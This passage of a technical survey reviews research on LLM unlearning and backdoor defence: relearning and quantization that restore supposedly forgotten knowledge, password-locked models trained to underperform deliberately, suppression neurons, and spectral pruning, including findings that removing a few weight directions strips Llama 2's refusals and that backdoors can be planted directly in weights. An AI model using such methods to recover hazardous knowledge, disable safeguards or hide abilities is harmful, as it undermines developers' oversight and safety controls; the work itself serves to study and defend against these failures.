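Hu, Kale and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark, BLUR, to test which harmless text works best for relearning. For each forgotten subject, it includes closely related text, text from a broader or neighbouring field, and meaningless "Lorem ipsum" filler. They measured how much of the original model's answer reappeared. For a model that had unlearned Harry Potter through gradient ascent, the score was 0.29 before relearning. It rose to 0.49 with closely related text and 0.35 with text about wizards and magic, but stayed at 0.29 with filler. They concluded that relearning works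 better when the text is closer to the forgotten subject.

In *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) argue that this ranking came largely from the benchmark's training procedure. The sets differed in size, so a single pass gave the larger ones more training steps. Recovery also rises and falls during training, so the result depends on when training stops. When they trained on each set for the same number of steps and took the best score reached during training, most of the advantage of related text disappeared. On Harry Potter, even the filler did about as well as the other sets.

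Their own explanation is sentence structure. They tested it on TOFU, a set of questions about 200 invented authors, after making a model forget ten of the authors. They then tried to recover those ten authors' full names with two retraining sets. One had other questions about the same ten authors, such as where they were born. The other had questions about the full names of different authors, which the model was supposed to remember.

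Training on questions in the same format as the forgotten ones, but with no facts in common, recovered the names much more reliably than training on questions about the same authors. After 50 steps of gradient ascent, the same-format questions restored names within a few updates, while the questions about the same authors recovered nothing.

Yoon and colleagues trace this recovery to the way the answers begin. Nearly all of them start with a phrase like "The full name of the author is", so unlearning can block the answer by suppressing the phrase, with little effect on the name. The loss on the phrase did rise faster than the loss on the name during unlearning. Retraining on questions in the same format makes the phrase likely again, and the model then produces the name too.

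When the forget questions were paraphrased in many different ways before unlearning, then after 50 unlearning steps, retraining on the same-format questions no longer recovered any names, and the model kept more of its other knowledge. A different kind of retraining might still recover the names, so this doesn't prove that unlearning removed them from the weights.

### When nothing comes back

A model can resist relearning because it no longer works properly. In *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, Ataee and Triantafillou (2026) gave 11 unlearned versions of Llama-3.1-8B the same small amount of relearning on WMDP. They also measured how much unlearning had changed the model internally. For each weight θᵢ, they averaged the squared gradient of the loss L over a set of texts:

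Fᵢ = (1/n) Σ (∂L/∂θᵢ)²

They then computed how far the whole list of these values had moved from its starting point. A large shift on ordinary Wikipedia text means unlearning affected much more than its target.

| Unlearning methods | Shift on ordinary text | Accuracy regained on the forgotten subject |
|---|---|---|
| ATU, RSV, Obliviate | under 1% | −0.002 to 0.006 |
| RMU, Adaptive-RMU, NPO, SimNPO, DPO | 0.2% to 2.2% | 0.06 to 0.30 |
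| Gradient ascent, gradient difference, LoKU+FILA | 11% to 15% | 0 to 0.012 |

RMU cut accuracy on the forbidden questions by 48% of its original value, and gradient ascent cut it by 55%. After relearning, the RMU model regained 27 percentage points and the gradient ascent model almost none. However, gradient ascent had also raised perplexity on ordinary text about a thousandfold, leaving the model unable to do much of anything, so its failure to relearn is not evidence that the knowledge was gone.

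The models treated with the methods in the first row regained nothing for the opposite reason. Those methods had hardly changed the models, so they had lost nothing to regain.

A relearning result is therefore meaningful only alongside a measure of general ability. The filtered models of O'Brien and colleagues pass this check because they matched the unfiltered model on unrelated tests. The 0.27 for RMU also has a limitation. All 11 models started out with the knowledge, so the comparison can't separate what relearning uncovered from what it taught.

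### Recovery by rounding

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, recovered forgotten text with no training at all. Quantization rounds a model's weights to a small number of levels so that the model takes up less memory. With N bits per weight, it replaces a weight w by

Q(w) = Δ · round(w/Δ), with Δ = max|w| / 2ᴺ⁻¹

For unlearning methods that also protect general ability, rounding the model's weights to 4 bits raised the share of supposedly forgotten knowledge that the model still showed from an average of 21% to 83%. Rounding to 8 bits made little difference. Rounding uses no information about the forgotten subject, so it can't teach the model anything.

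Unlearning moves each weight only slightly, because developers use learning rates at least ten times smaller than in ordinary training to avoid damaging the model. Suppose the largest weight is 200. Rounding to 4 bits then gives levels 25 apart, and rounding to 8 bits gives levels about 1.6 apart. If the weights are spread evenly between levels, a change of 1 has a 4% chance of moving a weight to a different level with 4 bits and a 64% chance with 8. Rounding to 4 bits therefore erases most of the changes and leaves a model close to the one before unlearning.

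Zhang and colleagues included the right control, a model fine-tuned without the forget set. The table gives their scores for the Harry Potter novels. A score of 100 means a perfect match with the reference text. NPO is an unlearning method that treats the forget set as examples of answers to avoid.

| Model | Reciting passages, full precision | Reciting passages, 4 bits | Answering questions, full precision | Answering questions, 4 bits |
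|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 99.8 | 85.3 | 59.4 | 36.8 |
| Fine-tuned without the novels | 14.3 | 13.6 | 28.9 | 24.1 |
| Gradient ascent, kept close to the original on the retain set | 13.0 | 75.6 | 15.1 | 34.6 |
| NPO with training on the retain set | 0.4 | 66.0 | 13.4 | 31.9 |
| Gradient ascent alone | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The recited passages are stronger evidence than the questions. After rounding, the two protected models scored 75.6 and 66.0 on the passages, far above the 13.6 of the model fine-tuned without the novels. On the questions, that model scored 24.1 and the original only 36.8, a gap so small that it is hard to tell recovered knowledge from general familiarity with the books.

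Unlearning by gradient ascent alone seems to resist rounding, but the resulting model also scored zero on the material it was supposed to keep, the same kind of collapse that Ataee and Triantafillou found.

Zhang and colleagues tried to prevent the recovery by making larger changes to the parts of the model most involved in the forget set. This kept most of the text from returning, but the results depended heavily on the settings. In one case, the model's score on a truthfulness test fell from 35 to 0.2.

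### Abilities behind a password

Unlearning tries to erase knowledge, while other experiments train a model not to use an ability it still has, so the researchers know from the start what the model can do. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned models to perform at full strength when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. The password works like a backdoor trigger, except that it brings out the model's full ability. For programming, a model with 7 billion parameters learned to copy the poor answers of a model with 1 billion.

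The researchers then tried to unlock the models without the password. Fine-tuning on a single good solution was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance in programming and mathematics. One solved problem can't teach a model to program, so a control is hardly needed to show that the ability was already there. Recovering performance on MMLU's multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples, perhaps because a one-letter answer gives the model much less to learn from than a full solution.

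Training on examples from one kind of problem also unlocked performance on others, including some that Greenblatt and colleagues had locked with a different password. The model seems to have learned a general tendency to underperform, which training on one task could undo. Deeb and Roger rely on the same kind of generalization when they retrain on T and test on V.

Unlocking didn't always work. Training the locked model on a mediocre model's solutions raised its performance above the mediocre model's level but not to its own full strength, however many examples the researchers used. Unlocking also fell short when the locked model couldn't imitate the examples well. If nobody can provide good solutions but someone can recognise them, reinforcement learning often recovers most of the ability, as long as the model's first attempts aren't too poor. A failed attempt to bring out an ability is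 therefore weak evidence that the model lacks it, especially if the ability exceeds that of the people writing the examples.

### A few units that block an ability

Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, studied what changes inside a model when an ability seems to vanish. They used small transformers whose abilities they knew exactly. Some came from a tool that converts a program directly into weights, and others learned counting and indexing tasks on strings from an artificial grammar.

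Jain and colleagues started with a model that could count how often a certain letter, say "a", occurs in a string. They fine-tuned it to count "b" instead, on strings where the b's always outnumbered the a's by the same amount. If that amount is 3, the model can get every answer right by counting the a's and adding 3. It then appears to have lost the ability to count a's and learned to count b's, though it still relies on counting a's. Jain and colleagues call the added step a "wrapper".

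The wrapper often depended on only a few weights or neurons, and pruning them restored the model's original task and removed the new one. While the wrapper was in place, a linear readout of the activations could still recover the original answer, and a few steps of training on the old data restored the original ability. Language models trained on simple children's stories gave similar results, though they are also far smaller than the models people use.

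Of all the experiments here, this one comes closest to locating something, but it located the pruned units that were blocking the ability. The ability itself was in the rest of the network. The pruned units weren't dormant on the new task either, because deleting them changed the model's answers. As in Sharma and colleagues' work on small singular values, deleting part of the model released an ability instead of removing it.

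This work shows that the knowledge survives somewhere in the weights, but not that it is in dormant neurons or low-variance directions. Retraining can undo suppression anywhere in the model, and the score would rise in the same way wherever the facts themselves were stored.

Deeb and Roger tested unlearning on knowledge whose location in the model they knew. They taught a model invented birthdays by training only the first half of its layers, then made it unlearn some of them by training only the second half. Accuracy fell to 35% on the unlearned birthdays and was 82% on the others. Retraining quickly raised accuracy on the unlearned birthdays to 83%. The information had remained in the first half of the layers, which unlearning did not change, but the scores alone could not have shown this. To locate such knowledge in an ordinary model, researchers have to compare its weights or activations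 before unlearning, after unlearning, and after relearning.

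## Which directions unlearning changes and relearning restores

Xiao and colleagues made this three-way comparison in Llama-3.1-8B. Unlearning mostly changed the directions in which activations vary most, and relearning mostly undid those changes. They then built an unlearning method that avoids those directions, but its results depend heavily on what they combine it with.

### Measuring change and recovery

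They ran the forget set through the original model and recorded the feed-forward output of each of its 32 layers at every token. Each output is a list of 4,096 numbers. PCA gave 4,096 components per layer, v₁ to v₄₀₉₆, ordered by decreasing variance. The first few held most of the variance.

They recorded the same tokens again after unlearning and after relearning. If hₒ, hᵤ and hᵣ are a token's activations in the original, unlearned and relearned models, then for component k

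change ratio = |(hᵤ − hₒ)·vₖ| / Σⱼ |(hᵤ − hₒ)·vⱼ|

recovery ratio = (hᵤ − hᵣ)·vₖ / (hᵤ − hₒ)·vₖ

A component's change ratio is its share of the total change from unlearning. If unlearning moves a component from 10 to 0 and relearning brings it back to 9, its recovery ratio is 90%.

Unlearning with gradient ascent mostly changed the dominant components, and relearning often reversed more than 90% of that change. The minor components changed little, and relearning reversed a smaller share of their change. Xiao and colleagues found the same pattern with three other unlearning methods, with LoRA instead of full fine-tuning, and with only a quarter of the forget set.

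The minor components changed little only in absolute terms. According to the paper's theory, the squared change along a component is roughly proportional to its variance. A component with variance 100 therefore moves about ten times as far as one with variance 1, but its standard deviation was also ten times as large before unlearning, so both change about equally relative to their ordinary spread. The recovery ratio is also less reliable for minor components, because it divides by a very small change.

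### Why dominant components recover faster

Xiao and colleagues derive an approximation for how much of the change relearning reverses:

recovery of component k ≈ 1 − exp(−cσₖ²T)

Here σₖ² is the component's variance, T is the number of relearning steps and c is a constant. If c = 0.01 and T = 5, a component with variance 100 recovers by 1 − exp(−5), or 99%, and one with variance 1 recovers by 1 − exp(−0.05), or 5%. The lower-variance component would need about 460 steps to reach 99%.

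The reason is the weak gradient along little-used directions, as in the earlier calculation about backdoors.

The derivation assumes that activations respond to changes in the weights along a straight line:

h(x) ≈ hₒ(x) + J(x)Δθ

where J(x) holds the slopes at the original weights and Δθ is the change in the weights. This is the neural tangent kernel linearization, which is exact only for infinitely wide networks and reasonable for small changes in ordinary ones. The derivation also assumes that the attacker's data has the same dominant components as the forget set.

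Because the formula predicts full recovery in every component after enough steps, Xiao and colleagues add a second argument. They think minor components mostly carry details of individual texts, so the gradients from different relearning examples point in different directions and largely cancel. If so, an attacker who trains on some forgotten facts can't restore the details of others, however long the training lasts.

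### Two ways to avoid the dominant directions

The remedy, minor component unlearning, deletes the dominant directions from the activations before computing the unlearning loss:

P(h) = h − Σ (h·vₖ)vₖ, for k from 0 to K − 1

The extra direction v₀ is the average activation, scaled to length 1. Xiao and colleagues mostly apply this to MLP Breaking, a method that pushes the feed-forward outputs away from their original values (MLP is another name for the feed-forward part). Leaving out a sum over tokens, its loss is

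max(0, h·hₒ / ‖hₒ‖²)

and the new version uses P(h) and P(hₒ) instead of h and hₒ. Changing the dominant components no longer lowers the loss, so training has to change something else. It can still move the dominant components as a side effect, because the same weights affect both.

K is only 8 or 32 in the main experiments, so the "minor components" are the other 4,088 or 4,064 of the 4,096 directions. Many of these are quite active, so they don't form a low-variance subspace in the sense of one that is nearly inactive.

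Sondej and Yang (2025) introduced MLP Breaking in *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* and paired it with a filter on the gradients. They remove the average and the top principal components from a layer's input a (24 components) and its output gradient g (36 components) before multiplying the two to get the weight update.

In ordinary unlearning, an update meant to remove one fact also damages similar facts. In a small Llama model, the update for forgetting that the capital of France is Paris had a cosine similarity of 0.84 with the update for forgetting that the capital of Spain is Madrid, where 1 means the same direction. For "Salt contains sodium", the similarity was only 0.10. The updates for the two capitals overlap because most of the model's activations represent what the two sentences have in common. Removing these common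 components makes the update more specific to the fact.

### Results after relearning

Xiao and colleagues tested the methods on 203 questions from WMDP-Cyber, the part of WMDP about cyberattacks. They followed Deeb and Roger's procedure, retraining on 80% of the facts and testing on the rest. The original model scored 57.6%, compared with 25% for guessing.

| Unlearning method | Rise in loss on Wikipedia text | Accuracy before relearning | Accuracy after relearning |
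|---|---|---|---|
| MLP Breaking | 13.2% | 27.3% | 55.8% |
| With projection | 10.5% | 26.0% | 52.0% |
| With gradient filtering | 0.1% | 20.2% | 37.2% |
| With both | 0.1% | 25.9% | 31.6% |

Projection alone lowers accuracy after relearning by only 3.8 percentage points, which leaves it close to the original model's. Adding projection to gradient filtering lowers accuracy by 5.6 points more than filtering alone. The test has only about 41 questions, so 5.6 points is about two questions. But the combination also beat filtering alone on WMDP's biology questions and on the years of historical events, and in two other models, so the effect is probably real.

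Gradient filtering reduces the recovery of knowledge through relearning the most, and Xiao and colleagues' measurements don't fully explain why. With filtering, unlearning still changed mostly dominant components and relearning still restored them, but much less of the knowledge came back. A component's share of the change therefore poorly predicts how much knowledge an attacker will recover.

Xiao and colleagues suggest looking at the weights instead. In their approximation, a change to a weight matrix fades at a rate proportional to α × β, where α is the average squared input along the change's input direction and β is the average squared gradient along its output direction. Filtering removes the directions where α and β are largest, so the remaining changes fade slowly.

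Sondej and Yang explain the benefit in terms of damage to the model's general ability. In 50 unlearning runs, they recorded the accuracy on forgotten questions when the loss on the retain set had risen by 0.1%. Relearning restored accuracy to at most that level, so an attacker could undo only the unlearning that came after the damage started. They found the 0.1% threshold by trial and error, so it may not hold for other models.

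This explanation fits the table, since the two models that unlearning badly damaged also recovered almost completely. It can't explain the last step, from 37.2% to 31.6%, because the models with those two figures had the same small rise in loss. The two explanations also overlap, since changing directions that all texts use is an obvious way to cause general damage.

Sharpness-aware minimization can also improve on filtering, without selecting dominant directions to avoid. It trains a model so that small changes to its weights don't undo the result. Combined with filtering, it kept accuracy after relearning to 28.5% on the cyber questions, lower than projection's 31.6%, but projection kept accuracy lower on the biology questions (26.4% against 31.4%) and on the years (30.9% against 36.9%).

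### Does it matter which directions the loss ignores?

Xiao and colleagues tested whether deleting any set of directions would have the same effect as deleting the top ones. They kept gradient filtering on and deleted different sets of the same size. The "middle" set is the K components right after the top K.

| Directions deleted from the loss | Cyber questions after relearning (K = 32) | Biology questions after relearning (K = 8) |
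|---|---|---|
| None | 37.2% | 29.7% |
| Top | 31.6% | 26.4% |
| Middle | 36.9% | 29.3% |
| Random | 37.6% | 29.7% |

Only the top directions made a noticeable difference. This is the best evidence for the explanation, because it rules out a general benefit from a restricted loss.

However, before relearning, the model that ignored the top directions scored 25.9% on the cyber questions and the others about 20%, so it may have unlearned less. Xiao and colleagues therefore also compared models with nearly the same accuracy before relearning. On the cyber questions, relearning raised accuracy from 23.6% to 38.9% in a model with filtering alone, and from 23.9% to 32.6% in one with projection as well. On the biology questions, the increases were from 23.2% to 29.6% and from 22.8% to 25.4%, respectively. The models with projection still regained less accuracy, although they needed more training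 to reach the same starting point (208 steps instead of 96 on the cyber questions).

The results for different values of K are less favorable to the "minor components" idea. On the cyber questions, deleting only two directions, the average and the first principal component, lowered accuracy after relearning to 32.4%, almost as low as deleting 32. On the biology questions, deleting two directions made things worse (36.7%), while deleting four gave 24.3%. These results support the claim that unlearning should avoid a few very strong directions, which is much weaker than the claim that it should target the weakest ones.

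Xiao and colleagues also tried an attacker who has the original model and trains the unlearned one to reproduce its activations. Someone who already had the original model would not need to do this, but the attack directly tests whether the changes are reversible. Accuracy on the cyber questions rose from 19.1% to 35.8% with filtering alone, and from 25.8% to 28.7% with both filtering and projection.

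### Stored there, or only hard to reverse there?

One reading of these results is that the minor components store the knowledge that survives ordinary unlearning. In this view, unlearning disrupts the dominant components, and relearning repairs them so that the model can again use what the minor components store. The other reading is that the knowledge may be anywhere, and changes to the minor components are just hard to reverse.

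The recovery formula supports only the second reading, because it would apply equally to a change unrelated to the forgotten facts. The argument about cancelling gradients is closer to the first reading, because it assumes that minor components carry the details of individual texts.

*RepSelect* (Sondej, Yang and Mahdi, 2026) introduces a successor to the gradient filter that shrinks up to 512 of the strongest components of each weight gradient instead of deleting a few dozen. The paper reports that, in one Llama model, the forget-set sentences with the largest scores on the top component were about broad themes such as bioterrorism, while those for the 400th component included a statement about a particular strain of rotavirus. The strong directions seem to represent general subjects and the weak ones specific facts.

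But the 400th component of a Qwen model responded to a basic sentence classifying a pathogen as a bacterium. Retain-set texts also activated the weaker components more than forget-set texts did, on average. In Llama-3.1-8B, the top ten components held 4.3 times as large a share of the variance on the forget set as on the retain set. For components 300 to 400, the ratio was only 1.4. By that measure, the strong components are more specific to the forbidden subject. Part of the difference arises because the researchers computed the components from the forget set.

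They also confined the unlearning update to one band of components at a time. Updates in weaker bands generally removed more knowledge and left less that relearning could restore. This nearly separates the two readings, but a weak band also allows a larger update for the same damage to performance on ordinary text, so the better result could come from the size of the update, regardless of where the knowledge is.

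In a third experiment, Sondej and colleagues instead restricted the attacker to weak directions by deleting the top 512 directions from its updates, and tried steps up to ten times the normal size. If changes in weak directions last only because ordinary training produces weak gradients there, this attacker should be able to reverse them. The average probability the model gave to each token of a forgotten answer rose from 2.0% to 2.7%, compared with 3.8% after ordinary relearning and 16.0% in the original model. Weak gradients therefore do not fully explain why the changes last. But the attacker trained on other facts, and training on those might not help restore the missing ones, whether or not weak gradients are the full explanation.

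Swapping activations would be a more direct test. Researchers would start with a model that answers the held-out questions again after ordinary unlearning and relearning. While it answers one question, they would replace the minor components of its activations with those from another question and see which answer it gives. They would then repeat the test, swapping the dominant components instead. If the minor components store the facts, swapping them should change the answer to that of the second question, while swapping the dominant ones should not. For a fair comparison, both swaps would have to replace the same number of directions, since there are over a hundred times as many minor components as dominant ones. Neither Xiao and colleagues nor Sondej and colleagues report such a test.

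RepSelect works less well for general tendencies than for facts. Sondej and Yang expected this, because a tendency such as deceptiveness may depend on representations that are common in ordinary text. In Llama-3.1-8B, RepSelect lowered the average per-token probability of harmful answers about animal abuse from 15.6% to 12.8%, but relearning raised it to 17.8%. This weakness matters for hidden behaviour, much of which would be a tendency rather than a list of facts.

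### Neurons that suppress an answer

Yang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Erase or Hide?*, studied the same fragility neuron by neuron. They estimate each neuron's influence on an answer as

A = h × ∂P/∂h

where h is the neuron's activation and P is the probability of the answer. A positive A means that the neuron supports the answer, and a negative A means that it works against it. Erasing a fact should shrink the positive influences. Hiding it would leave them in place and add negative ones.

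Researchers made a 3-billion-parameter Llama model forget facts about celebrities and compared neurons' influence on the answers before and after. With most methods, negative influence grew much more than positive influence fell. The researchers call the neurons that now suppress the answer "spurious unlearning neurons". Retraining can disrupt these neurons, and the fact then comes back because the neurons that support it still work.

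Their remedy, SSIUU, adds a penalty to gradient difference whenever the influence of a neuron with negative A changes from one training step to the next, which discourages suppression from building up. The table shows accuracy on forgotten questions that weren't in the retraining data. This accuracy was 0% for every method before retraining.

| Method | After retraining on 10% of the forget set | On 30% | On harmless instructions |
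|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 68.4% | 73.3% | 16.7% |
| Gradient difference | 48.1% | 54.8% | 33.3% |
| RMU | 52.6% | 75.5% | 14.3% |
| NPO | 18.3% | 18.8% | 18.6% |
| SSIUU | 14.8% | 14.3% | 13.3% |

Models unlearned with SSIUU recovered far less knowledge after retraining than models unlearned with gradient difference, the method SSIUU builds on. Limiting suppression therefore seems to help, but NPO did nearly as well without SSIUU's penalty on suppression. The accuracy of a Qwen model unlearned with SSIUU rose to 29.4% after retraining on 30% of the forget set, so some knowledge probably remained in the model.

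The influence scores are estimated from gradients and can misstate the effect of switching off a neuron. A stronger test would be to switch off the suppressing neurons and check whether the answers return, as they did when Jain and colleagues pruned their "wrapper".

This account is compatible with Xiao and colleagues' results. A few neurons that suppress many answers at once would produce a similar change in many texts, and shared changes tend to show up in dominant components. Retraining on some of the facts would then remove the suppression for all of them. Neither account requires the knowledge to be in dormant units. Yang and colleagues found that the neurons supporting the forgotten answers were still active and still promoting them.

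### Deleting directions while the model runs

Wu, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable Unlearning Harmful Information in LLMs with Metamorphosis Representation Projection*, claim a more lasting removal. They leave the model's weights alone and insert a matrix after some of its layers:

P = I − QᵀQ

P removes the activations' components along the rows of Q, which are orthonormal. Later layers can't reconstruct these components from the projected output. A second projection to remove another subject can't restore them either, so the method suits a series of deletion requests.

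To choose the directions, the method removes from the forget-set activations every direction that 200 retain-set examples use. It then initializes Q with the top principal components of the remainder and trains it. Each subject adds only two directions. Like neuron A in the earlier table, these directions are inactive on the retained examples but active on the forbidden subject. With so few examples, though, other useful text may depend on a direction that none of them use.

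In a test on LLaMA2-7B with school science questions, the model unlearned a topic about genes and traits, and an attacker then retrained it on two related biology topics. After five passes of retraining, accuracy on the unlearned topic was 38.3% with this method, compared with about 50% for other methods and 35% for guessing.

The projection is irreversible only while it stays in the model. Training changes only the inserted matrices, about 100,000 parameters in all, and leaves the original weights as they were. Anyone with the model's files can remove the matrices and recover the original model without relearning. Even with the matrices in place, the earlier layers still compute the forbidden information, and longer retraining might make them encode it in directions that P doesn't delete. Wu and colleagues' result is therefore more relevant to a company that lets customers fine-tune a model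 on its own servers than to one that publishes the weights.

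## Trials of spectral pruning as a removal tool

Wu, Wei and colleagues' projection can be removed, so a defender who wants a more permanent deletion has to edit the model's weights. "Spectral pruning" can refer to at least four such edits, which delete different things and require the defender to know different things.

### Four edits with one name

- Truncation keeps only the r largest singular values of a weight matrix W, as in Sharma and colleagues' LASER, and needs no data.
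- Variance pruning runs clean data through the model and deletes the input directions with the least variance. If these directions are the columns of V, W becomes W(I − VVᵀ).
- Output ranking runs examples of one particular behaviour through the model and ranks directions by how much the layer outputs along them.
- Trigger deletion removes a direction that the defender already knows carries the trigger's signal, as Karayalçin and colleagues did in vision transformers.

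Truncation and variance pruning are the only ones that a defender can use without knowing anything about the backdoor.

### A backdoor in the middle of the spectrum

Suppose a layer's weight matrix has four perpendicular input axes, each with its own output axis. Clean inputs average zero along every axis, and the table lists their typical (root-mean-square) size along each one.

| Axis | Singular value | Clean input | Triggered input | Clean output | Triggered output |
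|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1 | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 (backdoor) | 5 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 20 |
| 3 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 6 | 6 |
| 4 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Truncation deletes axis 4 first and axis 3 next. Together they supply 40 of the 140 units of average squared output on clean inputs, so deleting them removes 29% of that output, yet the backdoor still works perfectly. The third deletion removes the backdoor, but by then only one of the three useful axes is left.

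Variance pruning does much better here because it deletes axis 2 first, without hurting performance on clean inputs. But suppose the model uses a fifth axis only for Latvian, and the defender's data contains no Latvian. That axis also has zero variance on the data, so the defender has no reason to delete axis 2 but keep the fifth.

An attacker can also move the backdoor to axis 3, where clean inputs typically produce values around 3 and a trigger could produce 15. Axis 3 has the highest variance, so variance pruning would delete it last.

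### Ranking directions by their output

Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, developed a form of output ranking called ActSVD. It collects a layer's inputs on examples of a behaviour as the columns of a table X. It then looks for a simpler matrix Ŵ that gives nearly the same outputs on those examples:

minimise ‖WX − ŴX‖² over all Ŵ with at most r non-zero singular values

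The solution is Ŵ = UUᵀW, where the columns of U are the r strongest output directions in the singular value decomposition of WX. ActSVD decomposes this product, whereas truncation decomposes only W and principal component analysis decomposes only X. A direction therefore ranks high in ActSVD only if the examples activate it and W doesn't greatly shrink it. ActSVD doesn't account for how sensitive later layers are to each direction, which Salfati found to matter a great deal in GPT-2.

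In the four-axis example, ActSVD on triggered inputs ranks axis 2 first, with an output of 20, and axis 1 second, with 10. Deleting both would remove the backdoor but also 71% of the squared output on clean inputs. Wei and colleagues avoid this kind of damage with an orthogonal projection. Let Π_b project onto the output directions that matter most for the behaviour, and Π_u onto those that matter most for ordinary use. The part of the matrix specific to the behaviour is then

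ΔW = (I − Π_u)Π_b W

The factors apply from right to left. W computes the output, Π_b keeps the part along the behaviour's directions, and I − Π_u discards whatever ordinary use also needs. If Π_u covers axes 1, 3 and 4, only axis 2 is left.

### Pruning can delete safeguards too

Wei and colleagues used this method to study how Llama 2 chat models refuse harmful requests. They found that refusal depended on fewer than 100 of the 4,096 directions in each matrix, or about 2.5%. A related analysis of individual weights put the share at about 3%. Removing either set mostly stopped the models from refusing but did little harm to their general ability. To preserve that ability, the researchers had to separate the directions used for refusal from those used for ordinary tasks. When they skipped this step and deleted only the direction that mattered most for refusal, average accuracy on six general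 tests fell from 58% to 38%.

The method picks out a few directions that are specific to refusal and contribute little to the model's output on ordinary instructions. A backdoor in an idle direction also involves few directions and contributes little to ordinary output. A defender who deletes directions that are barely active on ordinary text may therefore remove the model's refusals as well, and a test of general ability wouldn't reveal the loss.

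Wei and colleagues also tried freezing the weights most important for refusal and fine-tuning the rest on harmless instructions. With 50 or more training examples, the model's refusals broke down just as badly with nearly half the weights frozen as with none. They suggest that fine-tuning creates new routes that bypass the frozen weights. If so, finding the weights a behaviour depends on today doesn't show that it must depend on them. All these results come from the Llama 2 chat models, whose safety training differs from that of newer models.

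Even a defender who knows the trigger direction can run into this problem. *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (2026) found that the backdoor direction in language models correlated with the directions that control refusal, so deleting it made the models more harmful. Protecting the main refusal direction wasn't enough, because much of the overlap was with other refusal directions. The paper's method, NEEDLE, protects four refusal directions while editing the weights and requires no training.

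If the defender spares every direction that the backdoor shares with the model's normal behavior, part of the trigger's signal remains. Suppose 36% of the squared length of that signal is in the protected directions. Deleting the rest would leave that 36% in place, and whether the backdoor still works would depend on how strong a signal it needs.

### Pruning trials on language models

Many pruning trials on language models delete individual weights or whole components instead of directions. They still test the idea behind spectral pruning, which is that a backdoor takes up a small part of the model while general ability is spread widely.

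*ToxScreen* (2026) tested the idea that pruning weakens backdoors faster than it damages a model's general abilities. It used five methods: deleting attention heads, deleting feed-forward layers, deleting the smallest weights across the whole model, deleting the smallest weights layer by layer, and deleting weights at random. Each method removed 10%, 50% or 90% of its targets. For backdoors that suppress refusals, deleting heads or feed-forward layers reduced attack success faster than it reduced scores on a general knowledge test, as predicted. But a backdoor that changes sentiment persisted, and in some cases grew stronger as the model got worse. This may be because complying with a harmful request takes a coherent answer, while a badly damaged model can still express a sentiment.

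*Pruning Strategies for Backdoor Defense in LLMs* (Chapagain, Hamdi and Boubrahimi, 2025) compares six ways to choose which attention heads to delete when the trigger is unknown. Choosing by gradients worked best against triggers based on sentence structure, while reinforcement learning and a measure of uncertainty worked better against triggers based on writing style. A rule based on variance within each layer wasn't the best against either. The best rule therefore depends on the kind of trigger, which a defender may not know in advance.

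#### Small edits to the weights

Tanveer (2026), in *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs*, planted a short output directly in the weights of several models. In Phi-2, this changed about 5,600 of the 2.8 billion parameters (0.0002%). On eight ordinary reference prompts, the edited model's top prediction matched the original's at every position.

Tanveer then deleted the least active 1% of rows in the chosen weight matrices, without the fine-tuning that normally follows in fine-pruning. In the table, a score of 1 means the model still produced the planted output exactly, and lower scores mean at most a partial match.

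| Model | Before pruning | After 1% pruning |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| GPT-2 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| Phi-4-mini | 1.0 | 0.0 |

Pruning at 5% removed the Phi-2 output, but the result doesn't show how much ability the model lost. Phi-4-mini is a poor test of removal because the edit had already raised its perplexity on the reference prompts from 33 to 10,894, and few buyers would accept a model that damaged. Three other models scored zero before pruning, so their low scores afterwards aren't evidence of removal.

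Tanveer also counted "dormant" rows, meaning rows where at least 80% of the weights are smaller than 0.01. If backdoors needed idle capacity, models with more of these rows should be easier to edit. Gemma-2 had by far the most, at 37.5%, yet the first attempt to plant an output in it failed. The same kind of attempt succeeded in Llama-3.2-3B, which had 0.34%, and in Phi-4-mini, which had 0.009%. In follow-up tests on Gemma-2, three of four triggers worked. The count apparently doesn't predict much about how easily a model can be edited. It also measures only weights, and a row of small weights can belong to an active neuron.

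A check for unusually large or concentrated weight changes from the original model flagged a directly edited Llama model and one with a poisoned LoRA update, but it also flagged a harmless LoRA update. The most extreme change was 14.6 standard deviations above average in the poisoned update and 14.1 in the harmless one. Deleting every flagged direction would therefore also have removed legitimate training.

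In the dormant-neuron backdoor of Zeng and colleagues, each edited neuron supplies roughly one token of the planted output, so deleting one of them might break the backdoor. But pruning by activity may remove many harmless neurons before it reaches the edited ones. In spiking networks, which communicate in pulses, *Temporal Poisoning* (2026) found that pruning by activity failed because the backdoor used ordinary working neurons.

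### Why LoRA leaves backdoors in place

Fine-tuning on clean data sometimes weakens a backdoor, but usually less when it is done with LoRA. Researchers have often blamed the low rank of LoRA's update, which lets it change a matrix along only a few directions. Luong and Chen (2026) argue in *Why LoRA Fails to Forget* that it matters more that the update is too weak and points in the wrong directions.

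They analyse a poisoned linear classifier with weights W_pre. LoRA adds an update ΔW, multiplied by a scaling factor s:

W′ = W_pre + sΔW

On a triggered input, the poisoned weights favour the attacker's class and the update favours the correct one. Leaving out a common factor, the correct class's lead is at least

−ρ_bd σ_pre + s ρ_eff σ_Δ

Here σ_pre and σ_Δ are the largest singular values of the poisoned weights and the update. The strength of the backdoor is ρ_bd, as a share of the largest effect those weights could have. The update's useful effect is ρ_eff = ρ_cl − ρ_tr, where ρ_cl is how strongly it favours the correct class on clean inputs and ρ_tr is how much the trigger can change that. The correct class wins once s exceeds

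s* = (ρ_bd/ρ_eff)(σ_pre/σ_Δ)

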